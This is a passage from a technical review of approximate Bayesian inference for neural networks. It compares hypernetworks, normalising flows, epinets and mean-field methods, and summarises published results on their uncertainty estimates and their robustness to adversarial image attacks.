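|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MC dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Mean-field | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| Function-space | 99.3% | 41.9% | 0.6% | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |

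Under the single-step attack, all four methods appear to detect altered images well. The score of 88.5 exceeds 87.5 because the attack failed on many images. Under the 40-step attack, three of the four rejected normal images before altered ones, even though the attack did not target uncertainty. HMC did better than random rejection on MNIST but slightly worse, at 47.7, on pictures of clothing. An ordinary network was 1.1% accurate under the 40-step attack, so the Bayesian methods did not protect accuracy either.

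Feng and colleagues did not test hypernetworks, but their results weaken the 2017 finding, because all four methods appeared to do well against a single-step attack and most of them failed at the same task against a stronger one. A more flexible q is also unlikely to solve the problem, because HMC approximates the exact posterior far more closely and still had an accuracy below 1%.

Feng and colleagues also re-examined earlier papers that had reported robust Bayesian networks, and traced the results to errors in the experiments. Several papers applied the softmax function twice, which weakens the gradients an attack depends on. In one case, numerical overflow made many gradients exactly zero. After corrections, the accuracy of an HMC network under a 40-step attack on MNIST fell from 97% to 2.2%. Another paper computed its attack from a single randomly chosen network, as Krueger and colleagues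 did in their main test. When Feng and colleagues attacked the averaged prediction instead and used standard settings, accuracy under a single-step attack fell from 25.3% to 8.6%.

Krueger and colleagues cited 2017 work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner to support the view that a distribution over weights is among the most effective defences. But Feng and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner broke a detector based on dropout uncertainty that year.

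### Attacks aimed at uncertainty itself

An attacker may target a classifier's uncertainty rather than its predicted class. If a system hands uncertain cases to a person, making familiar inputs look uncertain could overwhelm the reviewers, and making unfamiliar inputs look certain would keep them from review. Feng and colleagues also tested the second attack, altering only the unfamiliar images to make the classifier more certain about them. With MNIST as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data, the detection score fell from about 84 to 47 for HMC and to between 15 and 20 for the other three methods.

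These attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, used much smaller changes. They trained a network with two layers of ten units on MNIST by variational inference, with a q that allows some correlation between weights. They used notMNIST letters as the unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, the entropy of the averaged prediction was low for digits and higher for letters. They then limited the total change to each image to 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, this is a change of 0.018 per pixel.

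Changes of that size raised the entropy of digits enough to make the network nearly useless as a detector. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but changes within the same limit still removed almost all of the difference between letters and digits. The network was tiny, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. In a separate experiment on predicting wine quality, Arce and colleagues found that attackers who did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as those who did, provided they had the training data.

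The problem also affects larger networks built for practical tasks. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) reports that attacking a Bayesian version of an 18-layer network that detects artificially generated faces reduced its accuracy by 93.53% on average across images from five generators.

Researchers now tend to train networks explicitly against attacks instead of relying on a distribution over weights for protection. Feng and colleagues write that after nearly a decade of work, only training on adversarial inputs has held up, apart from methods with mathematical guarantees against much smaller changes. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) combines this training with variational inference by training Bayesian networks on attacked inputs, either alone or mixed equally with clean ones. Its tests include attacks that raise the entropy of the prediction and the two-stage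 attack that Feng and colleagues designed to cause errors while keeping uncertainty low.

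## How else can a network generate a distribution over weights?

Krueger and colleagues used an invertible hypernetwork so that they could compute the entropy in the ELBO, but this was computationally feasible only because the hypernetwork generated one scale per unit. Other methods bound the entropy, estimate it from samples, give each weight a Gaussian distribution with a known entropy, or drop the entropy term and get variation in the weights from another source.

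### Bounding the entropy

Multiplicative normalising flows, which Louizos and Welling proposed in 2017, combine a shared random factor with separate noise for each weight. In a fully connected layer, the weight from input unit i to output unit j follows

w_ij ~ N(z_i μ_ij, σ_ij²)

A normalising flow generates the factors z, so they can be correlated and their distribution can have several modes. Each input unit has its own factor. In the toy classifier, w₁ and w₂ would therefore have separate factors and separate noise. This would let w₂ keep its full prior spread, which it cannot do if both weights share a single scale.

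The density of z is known, and so is the density of w for a given z. The density of w alone is an integral over every possible z. Bayes' rule rewrites it as

q(w) = q(w | z) q(z) / q(z | w)

where only q(z | w) is unknown. Louizos and Welling train an auxiliary network, r(z | w), to approximate this term by inferring the factors from the weights. The objective becomes

E[log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log q(w | z) − log q(z) + log r(z | w)]

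This bound is lower than the ELBO by the average of KL(q(z | w) || r(z | w)), and the ELBO is itself a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

A poor auxiliary network removes the benefit of the factors. Suppose a weight is the sum of a random factor and separate noise, each with variance 0.25. If r ignores the weight and always returns q(z), the last two terms cancel, and the objective includes only the entropy of the noise, which is 0.35 nats below the entropy of the weight. The factor's variance then raises the loss without increasing the entropy in the objective, so in the one-weight model the optimiser shrinks that variance to zero and leaves a mean-field q.

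Louizos and Welling show that MC dropout corresponds to this loose bound, with factors of 0 or 1 and no separate noise. This may help explain why, on a small curve-fitting problem, MC dropout with a learned dropout rate gave the most "overfitted" uncertainty of the methods they compared.

The method requires two flows per layer, in addition to a mean and a variance for every weight. Louizos and Welling also capped the noise's standard deviation at 0.5 or 0.4 when computing the likelihood because this helped training avoid poor solutions, but the cap loosens the bound further.

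A small convolutional network with a flow-based q had an error rate of 0.7% on MNIST, compared with 0.9% for a mean-field q and 0.5% for dropout. On five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the error rate was 16% for the flows, 22% for the mean-field q and 16% for dropout. The flows gave notMNIST letters higher entropy than any other method did, but on the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of training, they were about as uncertain as the mean-field q. *Constraining cosmological parameters from N-body simulations with Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) later applied the same kind of q to simulations of the universe.

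### Estimating the divergence from samples

Pawlowski, Brock and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, allow any neural network to serve as the hypernetwork. Their method, Bayes by Hypernet, generates weights by feeding noise into an ordinary network with layers of 64, 256 and 512 units. The weights follow an implicit distribution, which is easy to sample from but has no computable density. The objective is still the ELBO, but the KL divergence to the prior has to be estimated from samples.

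A discriminator, a classifier trained to tell samples of q from samples of the prior p, can be used to estimate the KL divergence between them. The log-odds of a perfect discriminator equal log q(w) − log p(w), and their average over q is the KL divergence. The estimate becomes inaccurate when the two distributions hardly overlap. Suppose each weight has prior N(0, 1) and distribution N(0, 0.01) under q. The divergence is 1.81 nats per weight, or about 720,000 nats for a network with 400,000 weights. A discriminator with log-odds of 20 already classifies almost every sample correctly, so raising the log-odds towards 720,000 would barely reduce its training loss.

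The other way compares distances. If a sample from q is much closer to the nearest other sample from q than to the nearest sample from the prior, then q is denser there. For n samples from q and m from the prior, in d dimensions, the estimate is

KL ≈ (d/n) Σ log(distance to nearest prior sample / distance to nearest other q sample) + log(m/(n − 1))

The factor d appears because volume grows with the d-th power of distance, and it magnifies every error. With 400,000 weights, a 1% error in the ratio of distances changes the estimate by about 4,000 nats. Distances also become uninformative in high dimensions, because a handful of random samples all lie nearly the same distance apart. In the example above, the estimate would approach 1.96 nats per weight instead of 1.81, a total error of about 61,000 nats. For comparison, the log loss of random guessing on all 60,000 MNIST training images is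 only about 138,000 nats.

Pawlowski and colleagues avoided these problems by estimating the divergence for each weight separately and adding up the results, using five samples. They checked the estimators on Bayes by Backprop, where the exact answer is available. Entropy below is the average for notMNIST letters, as a share of its maximum:

| KL term | MNIST error | Entropy on letters | Runtime |
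|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.72% | 59% | 2,892 s |
| Distances, one weight at a time | 0.76% | 54% | 5,707 s |
| Distances, whole weight matrix | 0.88% | 42% | 4,644 s |
| Discriminator | 0.97% | 5% | 22,187 s |

This check could not reveal the main weakness of the weight-by-weight estimate, which is that it ignores correlations between weights. Under an independent prior, the full divergence is the sum of the divergences for single weights plus a term for those correlations. That term is zero for Bayes by Backprop, which treats the weights as independent, but it is 0.83 nats for two Gaussian weights with a correlation of 0.9.

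The omission is much larger for Bayes by Hypernet. Its noise vectors had one or eight entries, whereas a layer can have hundreds of thousands of weights. The generated weights for a layer therefore lie on a curve or a surface of at most eight dimensions, so the true KL divergence to a Gaussian prior is infinite. The objective that Pawlowski and colleagues maximised is not a lower bound on the log evidence, and it does not penalise q for varying in very few directions.

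They compared the method with others on MNIST, and on five CIFAR-10 classes with a 32-layer network, using the remaining five classes as unfamiliar inputs:

| Method | MNIST error | Entropy on letters | MNIST runtime | CIFAR error | Entropy, familiar classes | Entropy, unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.80% | 29% | 710 s | 13.58% | 17% | 32% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.49% | 35% | 2,721 s | 10.18% | 23% | 45% |
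| Bayes by Backprop | 0.72% | 59% | 2,892 s | 13.78% | 35% | 56% |
| MC dropout | 0.47% | 42% | 1,224 s | 24.74% | 54% | 65% |
| Multiplicative flows | 0.63% | 42% | 21,811 s | 12.82% | 18% | 38% |
| Bayes by Hypernet | 0.56% | 52% | 11,504 s | 13.62% | 32% | 49% |

On CIFAR, the deep ensemble had the lowest error and the largest difference in entropy between familiar and unfamiliar classes (22 percentage points, against 17 for Bayes by Hypernet), but it took more than six times as long to run. The hypernetworks are large. If 512 units feed every output, they need more than 500 parameters for each weight they generate, or about 200 million for a network with 400,000 weights.

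### Replacing the entropy with random targets

A hypernetwork trained without an entropy term normally collapses to a single set of weights. Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, prevent this by giving each noise input a slightly different problem to solve. Their hypermodel g turns a random index z into weights, and for regression it minimises

E_z[Σ (y + σ_w a·z − f(x; g(z)))² / (2σ_w²) + ‖g(z) − g₀(z)‖² / (2σ_p²)]

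Each data point has its own fixed random vector a, so the first term fits the weights for each index to a differently perturbed copy of the data. The second term pulls those weights towards g₀(z), the weights the untrained hypermodel generated for the same index.

In the one-weight model, this gives the exact posterior. Let e be the perturbation of the single observation and w₀ the starting weight, both drawn from N(0, 1). The loss for one index is ½(2 + e − w)² + ½(w − w₀)², which is lowest at

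w = 1 + (e + w₀)/2

If e and w₀ are independent, w has mean 1 and variance 0.5, as the posterior does. Perturbing only the data, or only the starting weight, gives a variance of 0.25. In the toy classifier, the data don't affect w₂, so w₂ stays at its starting value for each index and keeps the full spread of the prior across indices.

The index z must have enough dimensions to keep the chance correlation between e and w₀ small, because both depend on z. With 30 dimensions, this correlation typically has a magnitude of about 0.18, which would change the variance from 0.5 to about 0.41 or 0.59.

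A neural network that starts with large random weights trains slowly, so Dwaracherla and colleagues split each primary network into two parts. One is a fixed random network that depends on z and serves as a sample from the prior. The other starts near zero and learns the correction needed to fit the data.

A deep ensemble is the special case in which z picks one of several separately trained networks. In a linear hypermodel, the weights are g(z) = b + Cz, where the vector b and matrix C are trained. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that a linear hypermodel can produce essentially any distribution over functions with finitely many inputs, so a hypernetwork cannot represent more. But their proof requires a suitably large primary network, which receives z through its biases and transforms it as a hypernetwork otherwise would. They leave open whether hypernetworks train or generalise better.

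Hypermodels have been tested on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and learns only that action's reward. At each step, the agent drew one index and took the action that the resulting model rated best. With many independent actions, a linear hypermodel needed 50 to 100 times less computation than an ensemble to reach the same target performance. When a neural network determined the rewards, a linear hypermodel with a 30-dimensional index did about as well as ensembles when there were 200 actions, and better when there were more. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 300 members did not close the gap. In this experiment, both methods did better without perturbed data, so the variation among their models came from the fixed random networks and the random starting weights. These results measure the quality of decisions, not calibration.

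A linear hypermodel with a 30-dimensional index needs 31 parameters for each weight unless some are fixed. *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) notes that generating all the weights of a primary network this way is also hard to optimise, which makes problems such as Atari games very difficult. Exploration also requires repeated updates, and *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that it was often difficult to keep beliefs accurate as more data arrived. Its experiments used Gaussian processes and deep ensembles.

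### Adding the random index to the output

The epinet reduces the cost by leaving the primary network's weights alone. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, add a small network to an existing one:

output = primary network(x) + learned part(features, z) + fixed random part(x, z)

The features come from inside the primary network, often from its last hidden layer. The system needs only one pass through the primary network, however many indices it samples. Training minimises the ordinary log loss plus a penalty on squared weights, with no KL or entropy term. The learned part has to cancel the variation from the fixed part where there are training data, but that variation can remain elsewhere.

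An epinet does not define a distribution over the primary network's weights. Osband and colleagues call any network with a random index an epistemic neural network. They prove that this class includes every Bayesian neural network as well as other models, such as the epinet.

They evaluate joint predictions, which assign probabilities to several labels at once. Suppose two sampled networks both give class A a probability of 0.5, while another two give it 0.99 and 0.01. Both pairs average to 0.5 for a single label. But the probability that two labels of the same input are both A is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.49 for the second, because with the second pair, learning the first label would largely settle the next one. Unlike a log loss on single labels, a log loss on joint predictions therefore rewards disagreement where the networks can learn more.

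On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues added an epinet with a 30-dimensional index to a trained network whose weights stayed fixed. The combined model had a lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. It also beat MC dropout and three other single-model methods. Classification error and ordinary log loss hardly changed. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that epinets still make better joint predictions than single networks and ensembles when the images differ from the training data.

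Osband and colleagues prove that a linear epinet approaches the exact posterior as the index gains dimensions, but the proof uses perturbed data, which the ImageNet experiment did not. The learned part of the epinet also cannot distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if the primary network gives both the same features. Only the small random convolutional networks in the fixed part could do so, because they take the image itself as input.

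### Weights that depend on the input

A hypernetwork can also output the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each weight. The noise enters after the hypernetwork, so the KL divergence has an exact formula. Haq (2026), in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, makes these Gaussians depend on the input x. One version conditions every layer on x and another conditions each layer on the output of the layer before. The loss for one example is

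−E_q(w | x)[log p(y | x, w)] + β KL(q(w | x) || prior)

With β = 1, this loss is the negative ELBO of a model that draws new weights for every example, because the KL term appears once per example instead of once per dataset. More data at the same input would therefore not narrow q, so its spread is not epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. The same problem arises when code averages only the log-likelihood and adds the full KL term. Training also evaluates q only at training inputs, so any widening elsewhere depends on how the hypernetwork extrapolates.

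Haq compared networks with about 1,000 parameters on three artificial functions and three regression datasets. For an ensemble of ten, this limit applied to all the members together, and each trained for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. One dataset concerns the noise made by aerofoils, with training on the middle range of frequencies and extra tests at the extremes. Haq fitted a line to squared error against predicted variance, and treated a slope of 1 as ideal. The other columns show increases from the middle range to the extremes:

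| Method | Slope | Predicted variance | Squared error of single samples | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 10.14 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 9.74 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean-field | 4.49 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian hypernetwork, not conditioned on x | 1.01 | 18.9 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| FDN, conditioned on x | 1.40 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 5.9 |
| FDN, conditioned on previous layer | 1.00 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 0.3 |

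The measure nearly guarantees the last method's excellent slopes. Haq's squared error averages the errors of individual samples, so it equals the predicted variance plus the squared error of the average prediction. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it. A slope of 1 means only that the error of the average prediction has no linear relation to the predicted variance. Since the targets have a variance of 1 in the training data, an increase of 28.5 in predicted variance is far too large for an error that grew by 0.3. The ensemble has the opposite fault, because its error grew and its variance did not.

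Haq discarded the most uncertain predictions first and averaged the remaining error over all cut-offs. The average was 7.6 and 9.3 for the two FDN versions and 0.6 for the ensemble. Because the measure of error is the same, FDN's wide spread raises its average, as does poor ranking.

*Hyper-V2X* (Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag, 2026) applies a similar design to vehicles that share camera data to build an overhead map of their surroundings. A hypernetwork receives a summary of the combined data and outputs Gaussians over the weights of the decoder, the last part of the primary network. Generating only the decoder's weights limits the computation needed. The loss adds a weighted KL term to two prediction losses, so it resembles an ELBO but is not one in general.

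On OPV2V, a benchmark with 73 driving scenarios, the overlap between predicted and actual vehicle areas was 61.4%, compared with 60.4% for the same system without the hypernetwork. Feeding the hypernetwork random noise instead of the summary reduced it to 58.4%. MC dropout was the only other uncertainty method in the comparison:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
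| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.0168 | 0.1424 | 0.4631 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.7 | 0.0179 | 0.1624 | 0.5058 |
| Hyper-V2X | 0.0140 | 0.1618 | 0.5047 |

Lower is better in every column. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities and, like the log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule. Jagtap and colleagues describe Hyper-V2X as better on all three measures, but their figures show this only for ECE. Dropout was better on the other two at every rate except 0.7. Their "aleatoric uncertainty" is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty.

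### A posterior for a new dataset in one pass

All the methods so far must be retrained for each new dataset. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, train a network that takes a whole dataset D as input and outputs a distribution over the parameters w of a small model. They represent this distribution with either independent Gaussians or a normalising flow, so its density can always be computed. After training on many datasets, the network needs only a single pass to handle a new one.

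They compare two objectives. The first is the ELBO, averaged over datasets, with its entropy term. The second draws parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, and minimises

−E[log q(w | D)]

This objective has no entropy term, but q does not collapse, because different parameters can produce the same data and q must give probability to all of them. In the one-weight model, the best q for y = 2 is again N(1, 0.5). The objective minimises KL(posterior || q), which requires samples from the posterior. Simulation supplies these samples, but only for data that follow the assumed model.

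The ELBO version predicted much better than the simulation-trained version in high dimensions. On a 25-dimensional nonlinear regression, its squared error was about 102, compared with 98 for HMC, 539 for the best simulation-trained version, and 832 for parameters drawn from the prior. The ELBO version can also train on real data when the assumed model is wrong. In one such test, with Gaussians for q, the error was 14.7 for simulation training, 0.155 for the ELBO on simulated data, and 0.066 for the ELBO on data from the true process.

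These errors are a poor measure of uncertainty because Mittal and colleagues score each sampled model separately, so a collapsed q could do just as well. They also measured the squared distance between samples from q and samples from a long-running Monte Carlo method. In 100-dimensional linear regression, this distance was 13.5 for the prior and 4.8 with the ELBO. In the nonlinear regression, it fell only from 36.5 to 35.9. That posterior has many modes, so samples can be far apart and still give similar predictions, and Mittal and colleagues call the measure a crude proxy. For a mixture with two clusters, simulation training with a flow reduced the distance to 1.2, compared with 3.0 for the ELBO, because it covered both ways of labelling the clusters.

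The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Source of spread | KL or entropy term | Density of the weights | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative flows | Shared random factors and noise on each weight | Bound on the entropy | Not computable | MNIST, CIFAR-10 classes |
| Bayes by Hypernet | Noise fed to an unrestricted hypernetwork | KL estimated weight by weight | Not computable | MNIST, CIFAR-10 classes |
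| Hypermodels | Random index, random starting weights, fixed prior networks, sometimes perturbed data | None | Not needed | Bandit problems |
| Epinet | Random index and fixed prior networks | None | No distribution over primary weights | Synthetic data, CIFAR, ImageNet |
| FDN | Gaussian noise that depends on the input | Exact KL for each example | Computable for a given input or layer input | Small regression problems |
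| Hyper-V2X | Gaussian noise on decoder weights | Weighted KL | Computable for a given input | Shared vehicle perception |
| In-context estimation | Gaussian or flow that depends on the dataset | Entropy in the ELBO version only | Computable | Small regression, classification and mixture models |

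## Does a more flexible distribution over weights give better uncertainty?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that a more flexible q gives better uncertainty. The posterior of a neural network has correlated weights and many modes, and a mean-field Gaussian can represent neither. In the two-weight example from an earlier section, ignoring a correlation cut the variance of one prediction to a tenth of its correct value. Several theorems explain the serious faults of mean-field inference. But some richer families have given worse predictions, and much of the structure in a posterior has no effect on predictions.

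### Uncertainty between two clusters

Suppose the training inputs form two separate clusters. A good model should be confident within each cluster and less confident in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that a mean-field Gaussian often cannot produce this pattern in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Their theorem covers line segments that pass through the origin, and segments that cross a plane on which one input is zero at a right angle. Let a and b be the ends of such a segment, and let c be a point on it that is closer to the origin (or the plane) than both ends. Then

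Var f(c) ≤ Var f(a) + Var f(b)

If the standard deviation of the output is 0.1 at both ends, it cannot exceed 0.14 at c. The theorem depends only on the form of q, so a better optimiser or a different prior would not remove this limit.

To see why, hold the first-layer weights fixed. The output is then a sum of hidden activations hᵢ(x), each multiplied by an outgoing weight wᵢ, plus a bias b. Under q the outgoing weights are independent, so the variance of the output is

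Σ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

The square of a ReLU activation is convex, meaning its curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so this variance cannot have a hump between two low points. Correlated outgoing weights would add covariance terms, and negative ones could cancel the variance at the clusters while leaving it in the gap. Randomness in the first layer adds a second, non-convex part to the variance. Foong and colleagues show that this part obeys a similar restriction, which leads to the sum in the bound. Their result for MC dropout is slightly stronger when inputs are never dropped, because the first layer then has no randomness.

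The exact posterior's uncertainty does rise between clusters of data. Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane. HMC gave markedly higher uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters. So did a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose predictions can be computed exactly and which the exact posterior approaches as the network widens. Mean-field inference and MC dropout were as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

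### Hidden units that fall out of use

Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a mean-field network with 50 tanh units to predict Boston house prices. In 39 of the units, the distributions over the incoming weights returned to the prior, and the distribution over the outgoing weight became concentrated near zero, so those units had almost no influence on the predictions.

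The KL term explains this. The Boston data have 13 inputs, so each unit has 13 incoming weights but only one outgoing weight. With a N(0, 1) prior, narrowing q to a variance of 0.1 adds at least 0.70 nats per weight to the KL term, or 9.1 nats for all 13. Fixing the outgoing weight near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, adds only 1.8 nats. The incoming weights then hardly affect the likelihood, so they can return to the prior, where their KL is zero. Removing a unit therefore raises the ELBO if the unit improves the expected log-likelihood by less than about 7 nats.

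Poor optimisation does not seem to be why units fall out of use. Trippe and Turner also generated data from a network with 50 units and started q at the true weights, with small variances. Many units still fell out of use, though fewer with 100 data points than with 5. With so little data, the exact posterior would be very wide for most of the outgoing weights, whereas this q was tightly concentrated around zero for them.

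More flexible families did not do better. Trippe and Turner compared three Gaussian families, each of which contains the one before it. The first holds the variances fixed during training, at values tuned on held-out data. The second learns a variance for every weight, and the third also learns the correlations within each layer. These are the average log-likelihoods on test data, where higher is better:

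| Dataset | Fixed variances | Learned variances | Learned correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 |
| Energy | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Power | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| Yacht | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

The most flexible family came last on every dataset, although the difference on the wine data was negligible. Training may explain part of the gap, because Trippe and Turner could not use a technique for reducing gradient noise with the third family. They attribute the first family's good results to its fixed variances, which prevent the distribution over an outgoing weight from concentrating at zero.

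### Wide networks that ignore the data

Adding hidden units makes this worse. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a fixed dataset and any number of layers, the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian converge to those of the prior as the hidden layers widen. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise of constant variance and an odd activation function (φ(−a) = −φ(a)) with a bounded slope, such as tanh. An extension covers the sigmoid. Each weight has a N(0, 1) prior, and each layer after the first divides its sum by √M, where M is the width, to keep the outputs at a reasonable size.

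A linear network with one input and one hidden layer illustrates the argument. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√M) Σ vᵢwᵢx

where wᵢ is the incoming weight of unit i and vᵢ the outgoing one. Under a mean-field q, the mean of vᵢwᵢ is the product of the two means, so both must move away from zero. The KL cost of moving them is half the sum of their squares. The cheapest way to get a mean output of 1 at x = 1 is to give a single unit two means of M^(1/4), which costs √M nats. That is 10 nats for 100 units and 100 nats for 10,000. A fixed dataset can repay only a limited cost through a better fit, so beyond some width the best q leaves every mean at zero.

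Coker and colleagues extend this to other odd activations, for which symmetric noise in the incoming weights also averages out. They show that, with one hidden layer of width M, the mean prediction differs from the prior's by at most a constant times KL(q || prior)/√M. The KL divergence of the best q cannot grow with the width, because the prior would then have a higher ELBO. For Gaussian noise, they show that this divergence goes to zero as the width grows.

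Correlations remove the obstacle in the linear network. Suppose all the means are zero but vᵢ and wᵢ have a correlation of 1/√M in every unit. The mean output at x = 1 is again 1, and the total KL is about 0.5 nats at any width. With 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.01 within each unit replaces a shift that adds 100 nats to the KL of a mean-field q. This is a strong argument for a more flexible q, but specifically for one that can represent correlations between vᵢ and wᵢ.

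The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks because a ReLU activation has a positive average under the prior. Moving every outgoing weight by 1/√M therefore changes the mean prediction while adding half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which a wide ReLU network does not revert to the prior. On the other datasets they tried, wider ReLU networks still fitted the data worse, though it was not always clear that they were approaching the prior. The theoretical bounds are too loose to apply at ordinary widths. But in an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, networks with more than about 1,000 units had mean predictions within about 0.01 of the prior's.

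A common remedy is to reduce the weight on the KL term. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, find that the likelihood and KL terms balance in wide two-layer networks only if the KL weight depends suitably on the ratio of observations to units. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, calculate what such a remedy can restore in linear networks with one hidden layer. They first prove an exact form of overpruning, in which at most one hidden unit keeps a non-zero mean, and none does above a certain width. They then let the KL weight shrink as the network widens. For one test input in a simulation with 40 observations, the limits are:

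| Distribution | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exact posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, KL weight proportional to 1/√M | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, KL weight proportional to 1/M | 2.05 | 0.25 |

Each mean-field row uses the constant of proportionality that works best for it. The first schedule recovers the mean but leaves the variance at its prior value. The second recovers the variance but moves the mean to the least-squares prediction, as if there were no prior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that no power of M recovers both, but leave open whether the same holds for nonlinear networks.

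### Too uncertain on familiar inputs

Reversion to the prior makes a network too uncertain about familiar inputs, whereas mean-field inference is usually described as overconfident. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, explain how both faults can occur together. They study linear regression with the same prior variance for every weight. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one, even though the individual weight variances are too small.

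They also prove that the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the posterior's principal directions, is always 1, so overestimates in some directions balance underestimates in others. In the two-weight example, the ratio is 1.9 in the direction that the training data cover and 0.1 in the direction they don't. The exact variance is 19 times larger for the unfamiliar input than for a familiar one of the same size, but the mean-field variance is the same for both, so a detector that used it could not tell them apart.

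The excess can become extreme when there are many weights. Suppose that the prior variance is 1 and the data reduce the variance to 0.01 in only one direction, which involves all the weights equally. The mean-field variance in that direction is 0.02 with two weights and 0.91 with 1,024, because the approximation spreads the information from the data over all the weights.

Lowering the temperature makes predictions for familiar inputs more accurate, but it cannot restore the missing contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because in this model it multiplies every mean-field variance by the same factor. Odgers and colleagues tested the effect on real regression datasets, using models that are linear in a fixed set of nonlinear features. The temperature that best matched the exact predictions was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones. Their evidence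 from neural networks is preliminary. With the variational optimiser of Shen and colleagues, a network with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals around the training data than one with 16.

### Can depth replace correlations?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks do not need a complex q, because independent weights in several layers can produce the same predictions as correlated weights in fewer layers. For example, in the output c(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), where c, a₁ and a₂ are independent, the inputs are multiplied by ca₁ and ca₂, which share the factor c. If c has mean 0 and variance 0.9, and a₁ and a₂ each have mean 1 and variance 0.11, the products have variances of about 1 and a correlation of about 0.9, as in the two-weight posterior that a mean-field q could not match.

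Foong and colleagues agree that depth greatly increases what a mean-field q can express. They prove that, with two hidden layers and enough units, it can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. Their construction makes the early layers almost deterministic and uses two units in the second hidden layer, one to output the desired mean and one to output the desired standard deviation. The outgoing weight of the standard deviation unit has mean 0 and variance 1, so the unit adds the desired variance at each input.

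However, training does not find such solutions. In the experiment with two clusters, deeper mean-field networks were still often overconfident in the gap, with a standard deviation about a tenth of the Gaussian process's. When Foong and colleagues started training from a q that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. The overconfidence therefore comes at least partly from the ELBO itself, not only from the search for its maximum.

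The fault has practical consequences. Foong and colleagues used active learning to predict a property of naval engines from 14 measurements, starting with 5 random examples and adding the most uncertain one 50 times. These are the resulting test errors, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1:

| Method | 1 hidden layer, most uncertain | 1 hidden layer, random | 4 hidden layers, most uncertain | 4 hidden layers, random |
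|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by mean-field uncertainty was far worse than choosing them at random. It never picked examples from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, which lie roughly between the others. With more layers, it was barely better than random selection. For the Gaussian process, choosing examples by uncertainty cut the error by about two thirds in both cases.

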